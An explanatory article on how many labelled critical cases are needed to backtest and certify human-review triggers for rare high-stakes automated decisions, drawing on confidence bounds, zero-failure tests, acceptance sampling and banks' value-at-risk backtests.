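# Backtesting rare high-stakes decisions and certifying human review triggers: how much data it takes

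## What is being tested, and what counts as a miss?

A backtest runs a decision system on cases that an organisation has already dealt with and compares its output with what people now know about those cases. The method matters most where software makes most of an organisation's decisions, such as which insurance claims to pay or which transfers to release, and people review only a small share. The review trigger is the rule that picks that share. It can be a simple condition (any payment above a set sum), a risk score, or the software's own reported confidence. Software alone decides the remaining cases, called the unflagged pool.

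Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs a large system of roughly this kind. It checks products and features for privacy, safety and legal risks before launch, and does tens of thousands of these reviews a year. Protti (2026), Meta's compliance and privacy chief for products, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that in most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check for accuracy and concentrate on novel and high-impact matters. How much the software decides alone is disputed. NPR (2025) reported from internal documents that Meta was considering automated review even for youth risk and AI safety. Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions". In an interview covered in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, its deputy privacy chief went further and denied that AI was making risk decisions at all. But classifying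 a case as "low-risk" is itself a decision, and Meta has to use some rule to make it before anyone has looked at the case closely. If the rule misclassifies a case, nobody may notice until harm occurs.

A critical case here is a decision in which an unreviewed automated error would cause the serious harm that review is meant to prevent. Past examples are few because critical cases are rare and organisations work hard to keep them rare. Adding ordinary records does not make up for this shortage. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) simulated tests for a link between two variables, one of them a rare event. With the number of events held fixed, extra non-events did not improve two standard correlation tests, whose chance of detecting a real link stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. With 500 events, every test compared found the link essentially every time. An organisation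 with a million past decisions, thirty of them critical, therefore has about thirty data points for measuring how it handles critical cases.

The automated system can decide a critical case wrongly, and the trigger can fail to send it to a person. Each failure has its own miss rate, the fraction of critical cases in which it occurs. The same arithmetic applies to both, but they need different labels. Measuring the system's miss rate requires knowing the right decision in each critical case, while measuring the trigger's requires knowing only which cases were critical.

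Harm occurs only when the system gets a critical case wrong and the trigger also misses that case. If the two failures are unrelated, a system that errs on 10% of critical cases, with a trigger that misses 5% of them, would cause harm in 0.5% of critical cases (10% × 5%). The failures probably are related if the trigger relies on the system's own confidence, because such a trigger doesn't flag confident mistakes. In the worst case, the system is wrong on every critical case that the trigger misses, and harm occurs in 5% of critical cases.

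*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gives numbers for both failures. The system got about 1,425 test cases wrong, 28.5% of the total. A verification layer sent 27.7% of all cases to review, and those contained about 861 of the errors; the other 564 were not reviewed. The cases worth catching here are the system's errors, so the trigger's miss rate was about 40%. Reviewing the same number of cases at random would have missed about 72%, so the trigger was much better than chance, but few hospitals would want to rely on it.

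### The two-by-two table

A hypothetical organisation makes 100,000 decisions a year, of which 200 are critical. Its trigger sends 5,000 cases to human reviewers, including 190 of the critical ones. The other 10 critical cases stay in the unflagged pool. We assume for now that someone knows the true status of every case, though in practice nobody does.

| | Sent to review | Left unflagged | Total |
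|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | a = 190 | b = 10 | 200 |
| Not critical | c = 4,810 | d = 94,990 | 99,800 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | N = 100,000 |

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives the same table for any filter that decides which items people look at. All the rates come from its four cells.

| Quantity | Meaning | Formula | Value |
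|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | critical cases among all cases | (a + b) / N | 0.2% |
| Review share | cases sent to people, among all cases | (a + c) / N | 5% |
| Miss rate | unflagged cases among the critical | b / (a + b) | 5% |
| Recall | flagged cases among the critical | a / (a + b) | 95% |
| Missed mass | unflagged critical cases among all cases | b / N | 0.01% |
| Elusion rate | critical cases among the unflagged | b / (b + d) | about 0.0105% |
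| Precision | critical cases among the reviewed | a / (a + c) | 3.8% |

A precision of 3.8% means that reviewers see about 25 harmless cases for every critical one. Critical cases are still 19 times as common among the cases they review as they are overall.

The miss rate, the missed mass and the elusion rate all have the same numerator, the ten missed cases, and differ only in their denominators. The denominator greatly affects how good the result sounds. The organisation can truthfully say that 99.99% of its unflagged decisions were not critical. If it replaced the trigger with a random draw of 5,000 cases, it would catch about 10 critical cases and miss about 190, a miss rate of 95%. It could still truthfully say that 99.8% of its unflagged decisions were not critical, because when critical cases are rare, they make up a tiny share of almost any pool.

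The link between the rates is simple:

$$\text{missed mass} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{miss rate}$$

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which 1% of cases are critical and an audit shows a missed mass of at most 0.5%. The trigger could still miss half of all critical cases. At the running example's prevalence of 0.2%, the same result would be worthless, because a trigger that caught no critical cases would have a missed mass of only 0.2% and would pass. Missed mass is useful for tracking the absolute number of dangerous cases missed. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out, a legal team may care about that number, while researchers who screen studies for a systematic review usually want recall.

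The word "elusion" comes from litigation, where software sorts huge document collections into relevant and irrelevant. In an elusion test, as Reveal's *Evaluate Classifier* documentation describes it, people read a sample of what the model marked irrelevant and count the relevant documents in it. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recounts a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which such a sample contained no relevant documents, which gave a recall of 100%. An expert then read a random sample of the entire collection without knowing how the process had sorted it, and put recall at 64%. The software had shown the missed documents to human reviewers, who wrongly marked them irrelevant. Similarly, the 190 critical cases counted as caught in the table are those that reached a person, who may still have missed the problem.

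### What chance does to a small count

In practice an organisation has some number *n* of critical cases whose fate it knows, with *k* misses among them, and wants to learn about the true miss rate *m*. The standard tool is the binomial model, which treats each critical case as an independent draw with the same probability *m* of a miss, like tosses of a weighted coin. The probability of exactly *k* misses is

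$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} m^k (1-m)^{n-k}$$

and the probability of no misses at all is $(1-m)^n$. That last number is often larger than people expect. The statistician Graves (2025) works through an event that happens 1% of the time: a study of 100 people will see no events 36.6% of the time. The example organisation's trigger, with its true miss rate of 5%, would come through a backtest on 20 critical cases without a single miss 36% of the time.

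The model's weak point is its assumption that trials are independent. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials. If a trigger fails on an unusual invoice layout, twenty invoices with that layout are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

A confidence bound runs the binomial reasoning backwards. Suppose the backtest on 20 critical cases shows no misses. For each possible miss rate, one asks how likely so good a result would be if that rate were the true one. At 5% the answer is 36%, so a 5% miss rate is perfectly compatible with the data. At 10% it is 12%. At 13.9% it drops to 5%, and by convention that is where one stops. The one-sided 95% upper bound is therefore 13.9%. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, and in general it is the largest *m* for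 which a result of *k* or fewer misses still has a probability of at least α, with α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. With no misses it reduces to

$$U = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

which, as Lonkar stresses, never reaches zero however large *n* gets. The bound is one-sided because nobody worries that the miss rate is too low.

The "95%" describes the procedure. Bounds computed this way on repeated fresh samples will be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular trigger's true rate has a 95% chance of being under 13.9%, a claim that would require some prior view of how good triggers tend to be.

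Even a complete year of perfect labels leaves a fair amount of doubt about the miss rate. Ten misses in 200 critical cases is a rate of 5%, with an upper bound of about 8.3%. The 5% describes last year, but the organisation wants to know the miss rate of the process that will also produce next year's cases. That rate could be 8%, with last year's lower figure due to chance.

Power is the probability that a test reaches the right conclusion when a stated condition holds. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), on audits of language-model failures, uses the common narrower definition, the probability of detecting an effect that is present. A report on a review trigger should state the condition each time, because the test can pass a bad trigger or reject a good one. Suppose the organisation rejects its trigger if it finds any miss among 20 critical cases. The test's power to detect a true miss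 rate of 5% is then 64%, and its power to pass a trigger with a true miss rate of 1% is 82%. Neither probability is especially high. More cases would help, and how many depends on which miss rate the organisation needs to detect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly recommends sizing the test to the smallest difference that would change the decision, which here is the miss rate at which the organisation would take the trigger out of service.

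### Finding no problem and showing there is no large one

A backtest with no misses in 20 cases is compatible with a miss rate of nearly 14%. The statement "the backtest found no misses" is true, but many readers will take it to mean that the trigger works, which the data do not support.

Medicine has a long record of this mistake. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins (variceal bleeding) that enrolled 100 patients, although its reported sample size calculation required 1,800. If the difference the planners cared about was real, the trial had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. A test at the usual threshold produces a false alarm about as often when there is no difference, so the trial's result could barely distinguish the two cases. The investigators concluded that the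 treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval allowed for a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates.

ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), a guideline for drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, requires investigators who want to show that two treatments are equivalent to name in advance the largest difference they would accept. They may claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. A non-significant result is not enough to show equivalence. A certificate for a review trigger works the same way. The tester sets the largest tolerable miss rate in advance, computes the upper confidence bound on the trigger's miss rate, and passes the trigger only if the bound is below the limit. This gives a team with a good trigger a reason to collect more cases, whereas a team that could pass by finding no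 problem would do best to test as few as possible.

The same data can be enough to certify one system but far too little to detect a difference between two. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for sets of prompts that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a test has only a 22.6% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the rate. Yet a clean run, with no harmful answers to those 520 prompts, puts an upper bound of 0.57% on a single model's harm rate. It can't rule out rarer harm, because a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce a clean run 59.4% of the time.

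### Fixing the meaning of "critical" in advance

So far we have taken the 200 critical cases as given, but someone has to decide which cases are critical. Suppose a committee reviews the ten misses after the backtest and concludes, case by case and in good faith, that six were not critical after all. The miss rate falls from 5% (10 of 200) to about 2% (4 of 194). But nobody has reviewed the 190 caught cases with the same scepticism. If the committee had struck out 60% of those too, 76 caught cases and 4 misses would remain, and the miss rate would still be 5%.

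This is why ICH wants categories defined beforehand, because "knowledge of trial results could easily bias the choice of such criteria". Under its guideline, redefining a trial's main outcome after unblinding is almost always unacceptable. For document processing, Lonkar likewise wants severity classes and error limits fixed before anyone examines the test results, and says the class must depend on how the organisation uses the information. A wrong date is a nuisance in a search index but can be a legal disaster if it sets a filing deadline. Kaur would have AI laboratories register their harm categories in advance, and notes that a stricter scoring rule changes the harm rate, so results under different rules do not measure the same thing.

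Even a definition fixed early can be a bad one, and a shortage of examples pushes an organisation towards one that is too broad. Suppose the organisation also counts 1,800 moderately serious cases as critical, which gives it 2,000 cases to test on and a much tighter bound on the miss rate. If the trigger misses 9 of the moderate cases and the same 10 of the original 200, the overall miss rate is 0.95%, but the trigger still misses 5% of the cases that review exists to catch.

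## How many labelled outcomes are needed to detect a given miss rate?

Suppose the organisation has fixed its definition of a critical case, takes a sample of past ones, and checks whether the trigger sent each to a person. This must be a random sample of all critical cases, including those the trigger missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari warn against using critical cases found only by reviewing the flagged pool. The trigger caught all of those, so a backtest on them would show no misses however bad the trigger was. The calculations below also assume correct labels and independent cases, though real critical cases often come in clusters with one cause.

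### The chance of seeing at least one miss

A trigger with miss rate *m* gets through *n* critical cases without a miss with probability $(1-m)^n$, so the sample shows at least one miss with probability $1-(1-m)^n$. To make that probability at least *q*, the organisation needs $(1-m)^n \le 1-q$. Taking logarithms, and remembering that both are negative, gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-m)}$$

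If the miss rate is 5%, an 80% chance of seeing at least one miss requires ln(0.2)/ln(0.95) = 31.4 critical cases, which rounds up to 32. The table gives the number for other combinations.

| True miss rate | 80% chance of seeing a miss | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 80 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 161 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.5% | 322 | 460 | 598 | 919 |

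Calculated exactly, the sample needed for an 80% chance of seeing an event with a 1% rate at least once is 161. Graves puts it at 200 or more, but 200 would give an 87% chance.

Detecting a 1% miss rate takes about ten times as many cases as detecting a 10% miss rate. Raising the chance of seeing at least one miss from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more cases, because the number of cases needed is proportional to the logarithm of the chance of seeing no misses.

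### The zero-failure test and the rule of three

Most organisations hope to see no misses at all, and want to conclude from a clean sample that the miss rate is low. The same table answers that question. If the true miss rate were 5% or more, a sample of 59 critical cases would show at least one miss with a probability of at least 95%. A clean result would then come up at most 5% of the time. So a trigger that catches all 59 earns a certificate of "below 5%" with 95% confidence. This is the zero-failure test. Write *p* for the limit and δ for the accepted risk of passing a trigger whose miss rate is at the limit. The test then needs

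$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 95% confidence that means 29 critical cases for a 10% limit, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the same numbers for a different sample, drawn from the unflagged pool. Finding no critical decisions in 59 cases from that pool bounds only the elusion rate, the share of unflagged decisions that are critical. A 5% bound on that rate is uninformative when only 0.2% of all decisions are critical.

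The same 29 clean cases allow an organisation to claim a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence, below 5% with 77% confidence, or below 2% with 44% confidence. A reported limit therefore means little without its confidence level, and the organisation should fix both in advance.

The rule of three is a shortcut for 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

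$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} \qquad\text{and}\qquad U \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

where *U* is the upper bound after a clean sample. The rule gives 30, 60 and 300 cases where the exact formula gives 29, 59 and 299. Its small error is on the safe side. For 20 clean cases it gives a bound of 15% instead of the exact 13.9%.

Drug safety specialists use the rule when a trial shows no case of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups. It can be used the same way for a review trigger, but the bound for a subgroup is looser because there are fewer cases. If only 12 of 60 clean critical cases were cross-border transfers, the rule gives an upper bound of 25% (22% exactly) on the miss rate for those transfers, compared with 5% for the whole sample.

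According to the same work, regulators want companies to use the rule to classify the frequency of side effects that surface only after a drug is on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, because an upper bound is a poor estimate of the rate itself. A trigger with no misses in 29 cases has an upper bound of 10%, but its true miss rate may well be far lower.

The 3 in the approximation above is for 95% confidence; it becomes 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. Because the number changes with the confidence level, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a more flexible formula for small early trials.

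### Allowing some misses

A test that tolerates no misses is harsh, and the organisation can loosen it without giving up any confidence, provided it collects more cases. If it allows up to *c* misses, it needs the smallest *n* for which a trigger at the limit would pass with probability at most δ:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k} \le \delta$$

With *c* = 0 this is the zero-failure formula again. For 95% confidence the sample sizes are:

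| Misses allowed | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

For a 10% limit, the first allowed miss costs 17 more cases and the next two cost 15 each.

The sample sizes for the 5% limit also appear in engineering, where analysts run a simulation many times with random inputs to get a safe upper bound on the output's 95th percentile. OpenTURNS's *Estimation of a quantile by Wilks’ method*, documentation for a software library, gives the bound as the largest of 59 results, the second largest of 93, or the third largest of 124. As above, the reasoning is that all 59 results fall below the 95th percentile only 4.8% of the time. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, examined the 59-run version, which is common in nuclear safety analysis. On a distribution whose 95th percentile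 they knew, it gave a value about 41% too high, while the second largest of 93 runs was about 29% too high. In both settings, the smallest permissible sample gives a valid but very pessimistic answer.

The organisation has to choose the number of allowed misses before it starts. Suppose a team tests 29 cases and finds one miss. According to the table, one miss is acceptable in 46 cases, so the team adds 17, finds no further miss and declares a pass at the 10% limit. The team has now given the trigger two chances to pass. A trigger with a true miss rate of 10% passes in the first round 4.7% of the time and in the second another 2.5%, which raises the risk of a wrong pass from the intended 5% to 7.2%. If the team is also prepared to go on to 61 cases after a second miss, the risk reaches 9%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari allow sample sizes that depend on the labels seen so far, but only under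 a rule shown to be valid for that way of sampling.

### A good trigger can fail

Everything so far guards against passing a bad trigger, but people who plan these tests often forget the risk of rejecting a good one. A trigger with a true miss rate of 5%, half the 10% limit, should pass. The 29-case zero-failure test would reject it about 77% of the time, because its probability of passing is only 0.95²⁹, or about 23%.

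A trigger with a 1% miss rate would fail this test of 29 clean cases a quarter of the time. An organisation that plans on this test therefore needs a trigger with a true miss rate of 0.77% or less, about a thirteenth of the limit, to have an 80% chance of passing. The factor of 13 is almost the same for every zero-failure test at 95% confidence, because it is roughly ln(0.05)/ln(0.8).

Allowing a few misses raises the 5% trigger's chance of passing, but slowly. It passes the 46-case test 32% of the time, the 61-case test 41% and the 76-case test 47%.

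Factories have dealt with this problem for decades when deciding from a sample whether to accept a batch of parts. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives one equation for the buyer's risk of accepting a bad batch and another for the producer's risk of having a good one rejected. The handbook's example plan samples 52 items and accepts the batch if there are no more than three defects. Applied to a trigger, with misses counted as defects, this plan would pass a trigger with a 5% miss rate 74% of the time and one with a 10% miss rate 22% of the time. Allowing only one miss would lower those pass rates to 26% and 2.8%, so 52 cases are too few to keep both risks low, whatever the allowance.

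To certify "below 10%" with 95% confidence, and to pass a 5% trigger at least 80% of the time, the organisation needs *n* and *c* such that

$$P(K \le c \mid n,\ m = 0.10) \le 0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(K \le c \mid n,\ m = 0.05) \ge 0.80$$

where *K* is the number of misses in the sample. As NIST notes, such equations have no direct solution, but a computer can search for one. For each allowance *c*, it finds the smallest *n* that meets the first condition and then checks the second. With ten misses allowed, the smallest sample is 167 and the 5% trigger passes 78.4% of the time, just short. With eleven allowed, the smallest sample is 179. A 10% trigger then passes 4.9% of the time and a 5% trigger 81.3% of the time. So the answer is 179 critical cases with up to eleven misses, about six times the size of the 29-case test.

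Adding a few cases can lower the chance that a trigger with a 5% miss rate passes. With 190 cases, the limit is still eleven misses, because allowing twelve would pass too many triggers with a 10% miss rate, and the 5% trigger's chance of passing falls to 75.6%. The organisation should check the exact figures for its planned sample size.

A passing result will also be uncomfortable to certify. A trigger with a 5% miss rate will miss about nine of 179 critical cases, and somebody will have to sign a certificate listing those misses. A zero-failure test on 29 cases is no better at screening out a trigger with a 10% miss rate, even if a committee finds it more acceptable. It passes such a trigger 4.7% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the 179-case test, and it is much more likely to reject a decent trigger.

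### As the true rate nears the limit

How many cases the organisation needs depends heavily on how good the trigger really is. For a 10% limit at 95% confidence, these are the smallest tests that the trigger has at least an 80% chance of passing:

| True miss rate | Critical cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 29 | 0 | 86% |
| 1% | 46 | 1 | 92% |
| 2% | 61 | 2 | 88% |
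| 3% | 76 | 3 | 81% |
| 4% | 116 | 6 | 82% |
| 5% | 179 | 11 | 81% |

Beyond that the numbers climb fast. A standard approximation, which replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, shows why:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p(1-p)} + 0.842\sqrt{m(1-m)}}{p-m}\right)^2$$

Here 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of passing. For *p* = 10% and *m* = 5% the formula gives 183, close to the exact 179. Halving the gap between the limit and the true rate roughly quadruples the required sample, because the gap is in the denominator and the whole fraction is squared. With the limit still at 10%, a trigger with a true miss rate of 7% needs about 560 critical cases, one with 8% about 1,300, and one with 9% about 5,400.

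Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth (2019) calculated sample sizes for animal welfare audits in *How many to sample?*. Inspectors in these audits count rare bad outcomes, such as a failed stunning at slaughter, and compare the rate with a standard. When the true rate is 5%, an audit needs 598 animals for an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 7.5%. It needs 930 for a standard of 7% and 3,330 for 6%. For 5.5%, it needs more than 10,240, the largest sample they considered.

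They also calculated that, with a true rate of 5%, a sample of 312 animals gives an *expected* upper bound of 7.5%. The actual bound varies around that value, so an audit of this size would meet the 7.5% standard only about half the time. Planners could easily mistake 312 for the sample size they need, but raising that chance to 80% takes the extra 286 animals.

In one real audit that Hampton and colleagues re-examined, a captive bolt failed to stun 1 of 28 kangaroos immediately, a rate of 3.6% against a standard of at most 5%. A method with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would do as well or better 59% of the time, so the audit gave almost no evidence that the method met the standard. In another, 167 of 9,540 sheep died on a sea voyage, a rate of about 1.75% against a limit of 2%. Despite the large sample, this result was only narrowly significant at the 5% level (p = 0.042) because the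 rate was so close to the limit.

An organisation that sets its limit just above the miss rate it believes its trigger achieves will therefore find it nearly impossible to certify that the trigger meets the limit. Banks have a similar problem when they test their loss models on 250 trading days. The organisation can relax the limit, improve the trigger or find many more critical cases. Improving the trigger prevents harm and also reduces the number of cases the test needs. Lowering the miss rate from 5% to 3% cuts the sample from 179 cases to 76.

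### Comparing two triggers

Showing that a new trigger is better than the old one usually takes more data than certifying either, because chance affects both measured rates and the difference between them may be small. *The Low Base Rate Problem* (Miller, 2014) gives figures for website experiments, where the event is a purchase, but the same arithmetic applies to misses. Distinguishing a 5% rate from 5.5% takes 30,244 subjects per group. Distinguishing 1% from 1.1% takes 157,697, about a hundred times as many as for the same relative change from a 50% rate. Even an increase from 1% to 1.5% takes roughly 6,000 per group to detect.

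No organisation has that many critical cases, so only large differences between triggers can be detected. Suppose the old trigger misses 10% of critical cases and the new one misses 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with separate samples, a two-sided test at the 5% significance level needs about 435 critical cases per trigger. That is 870 in total, nearly five times as many as are needed to certify the new trigger against a fixed 10% limit.

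Unlike with website visitors, the organisation can run both triggers on the same past cases. Only the cases that one trigger catches and the other misses then help show which is better. If the two triggers miss cases independently, they disagree on about 14% of critical cases, and the comparison needs about 440 shared cases. If the new trigger catches everything the old one caught and more, they disagree on only 5%, and about 160 shared cases are enough. A new version that mostly adds rules to an old one is close to the second situation, so a paired comparison is much better there.

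### Why ordinary cases do not help

None of these formulas includes the total number of decisions, because only critical cases can count as misses. If a trigger catches all 30 of an organisation's critical cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%, whether those cases came from 15,000 records or 10 million.

Something similar holds for tests that, unlike a miss rate, use the ordinary cases, such as a test of whether a risk score is related to critical cases. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* shows this with simulations. In one set-up, the researchers drew a score for each case from a bell curve, with the averages for events and non-events 0.3 standard deviations apart. They tested for a link between score and event at the 5% significance level, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. Power is the share of repetitions in which the test found the link, which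 was always present.

| Events | Total cases | Power (Pearson correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.325 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.543 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 20,000 | 0.564 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 0.845 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 1.000 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 cases raised the power because the 100 cases included only 50 non-events. After that, adding 19,000 non-events raised it by two percentage points, while adding 50 events raised it by 28.

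A short calculation reproduces this pattern. The test compares two averages, and with $n_1$ events and $n_0$ non-events the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}}$$

in units of the score's standard deviation. With 50 of each it is 0.200. With 50 events and 19,950 non-events it is 0.142, and no number of further non-events can bring it below 0.141, the square root of 1/50. With 100 events it drops to about 0.100. Setting these against the true difference of 0.3 predicts powers of about 0.32, 0.56 and 0.85, almost exactly what the simulations found.

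Most of the ordinary cases can therefore be left out. In a second set of simulations with 100,000 cases, 100 of them events, the researchers kept all the events and only about 2,000 non-events. Power was 0.837, compared with 0.845 with the full data. An organisation that wants to study how its risk score behaves can do the same and focus its labelling on critical cases. It still needs ordinary cases to measure the review share and the number of false alarms, but a modest sample is enough.

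### From critical cases to labels

Someone has to examine past cases to find out which were critical. If the organisation labels cases at random, the average number of labels needed is the required number of critical cases divided by the prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.2%, finding 59 critical cases takes about 59/0.002 = 29,500 labels. At five minutes each, that is nearly 2,500 hours, more than a year for one full-time reviewer. The last column below is based on the hypothetical organisation's 100,000 decisions a year.

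| Test, at 95% confidence | Critical cases | Random labels | Years of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10%, no misses | 29 | 14,500 | 0.15 |
| Below 5%, no misses | 59 | 29,500 | 0.3 |
| Below 10%, up to 11 misses | 179 | 89,500 | 0.9 |
| Below 1%, no misses | 299 | 149,500 | 1.5 |

These figures are averages, so a random batch of 29,500 cases will contain fewer than 59 critical ones nearly half the time. To be 95% sure of finding at least 59, the organisation needs about 36,000 labels. If critical cases are ten times rarer, at 0.02%, every figure in the last two columns is ten times larger.

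Sampling first where critical cases are likely can considerably reduce the number of labels needed, but the sample cannot include more critical cases than occurred. If the organisation labelled every decision it made in a year, it would have about 200 critical cases. Even if the trigger caught all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.5%.

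## What do banks' backtests of rare losses show about power?

Banks have had to backtest their forecasts of rare trading losses since the late 1990s, and the regulators' own documents give the error rates of the test. Each day a bank's risk model forecasts a value-at-risk (VaR), a loss so large that the bank should lose more on only a small, fixed share of days. At the 99% level that share is 1%. If *F(x)* is the probability that the day's loss is at most *x*, then

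$$\text{VaR}_p = \min\{x : F(x) \ge p\}$$

An exceedance is a day on which the bank loses more than the forecast. It corresponds to a trigger's miss, and a trading day corresponds to a critical case, because any trading day could be an exceedance. A year has about 250 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should average 2.5 exceedances a year.

### Kupiec's test

The standard test of whether a bank has had too many comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, gives the formula for a year with *x* exceedances. It compares how well two rates explain the count, the intended 1% and the observed rate $\hat{p} = x/250$:

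$$LR = 2\left[\ln\left(\hat{p}^{\,x}(1-\hat{p})^{250-x}\right) - \ln\left(0.01^x \, 0.99^{250-x}\right)\right]$$

The test rejects a model when its statistic exceeds 3.84, which happens to an accurate model only 5% of the time in large samples. With 250 days, a model passes with one to six exceedances and fails with seven or more. It also fails with none, because it may be forecasting losses that are too large.

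A year is a small sample for this purpose. By the binomial formula, an accurate model fails Kupiec's test 9.5% of the time, mostly in years without any exceedance. The test catches a model with a true exceedance rate of 2%, twice what it should be, only 24% of the time.

### The three zones

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, uses a one-sided version. Its scheme dates from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Up to four exceedances in 250 days put a bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber (originally yellow), and ten or more in the red. The binomial formula gives the chance of each result, and the figures agree with those in the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

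| True exceedance rate | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone in about one year out of nine. A model whose loss forecasts are exceeded twice as often as intended stays in the green zone 44% of the time. At three times the intended rate, a model still stays there 13% of the time and reaches the red zone only 22% of the time. If losses follow a bell curve, such a model's loss forecasts would have to be nearly 25% higher to cover 99% of days instead of 97%.

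Moving the boundary doesn't help much. If regulators rejected every model with three or more exceedances, a model with a 2% rate would pass only 12% of the time, but 46% of accurate models would fail. The Committee gives this trade-off as its reason for having three zones. In the amber zone, the capital requirement rises with the number of exceedances, and the 1996 framework puts the burden on the bank to show that its model is sound. An organisation with an ambiguous backtest of its review trigger could similarly raise the review share until it has more evidence.

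A bank needs about 900 trading days, or more than three and a half years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% rate with at most a 5% chance of rejecting an accurate model.

A green result is also much weaker than a certificate. At 95% confidence, four exceedances in 250 days are compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. Even with no exceedances, the upper bound would be 1.19%, so no bank could certify a rate of 1% or less from one year of data, however good its model.

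### Exceedances that come together

All these figures assume that exceedances on different days are independent. In a market crisis they aren't, and a bank may have several in a week. The 1996 framework discusses a bank that reaches the red zone because of one sudden change in the markets. All ten exceedances would then have the same cause, and the Committee says they might call for a different response than ten separate incidents would.

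Christoffersen's test, which Lopez describes, checks for such clusters by comparing how often an exceedance follows another exceedance with how often one follows an ordinary day. If a bank has five exceedances in a year and no two fall on consecutive days, the test statistic is about 0.2, below the usual cut-off of 3.84. If they fall on five consecutive days, it is about 31. Kupiec's test and the Basel zones treat both years the same because they use only the number of exceedances.

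The combined test adds this statistic to Kupiec's. Lopez measured its power on simulated returns whose volatility changed over time. One inaccurate model based its forecasts on the last 500 days of returns and adapted slowly when volatility changed. Kupiec's test rejected it 23% of the time, and the combined test 33%. Another model, close to a method that many banks used, gave more weight to recent days. Kupiec's test rejected it 5.1% of the time and the combined test 6.7%, close to the 5% rate for an accurate model. Its forecasts were nearly right, so failing to reject it was a less serious error.

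For a review trigger, a cluster might be a run of misses on one type of fraud or on one customer's documents. An organisation can look for clusters by date, customer or document type, but with only two or three misses in total, a formal test has very little power to detect them.

### Loans that never default

Some banks that lend to governments, large companies or other banks may have no defaults on record, yet they must estimate the probability of default. Their problem is much closer to that of a trigger with no known misses. In the mid-2000s, Katja Pluto and Dirk Tasche proposed an estimation method that relies on the bank's ranking of its borrowers.

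Suppose a bank has 500 borrowers in its safest grade, 300 in the middle grade and 200 in the riskiest, and none has defaulted. The zero-failure bound for the safest grade alone would be 0.60% at 95% confidence. But if the ranking is right, the borrowers in the other two grades are at least as likely to default, and none of them did. The most pessimistic assumption that fits the ranking is that all 1,000 have the same default probability, so the bank can use all of them:

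$$U_{\text{safest}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.30\%$$

The figure for the middle grade can use the 500 borrowers in the middle and riskiest grades, which gives 0.60%. The figure for the riskiest grade can use only that grade's 200 borrowers, which gives 1.49%.

An organisation could use the same reasoning if it can rank critical cases by how hard they are for the trigger to catch. Clean results on hard cases then also count as evidence about easier ones, but not the other way round, and the hardest cases usually have the fewest examples. The organisation also has to defend the ranking, because a record without misses cannot test it.

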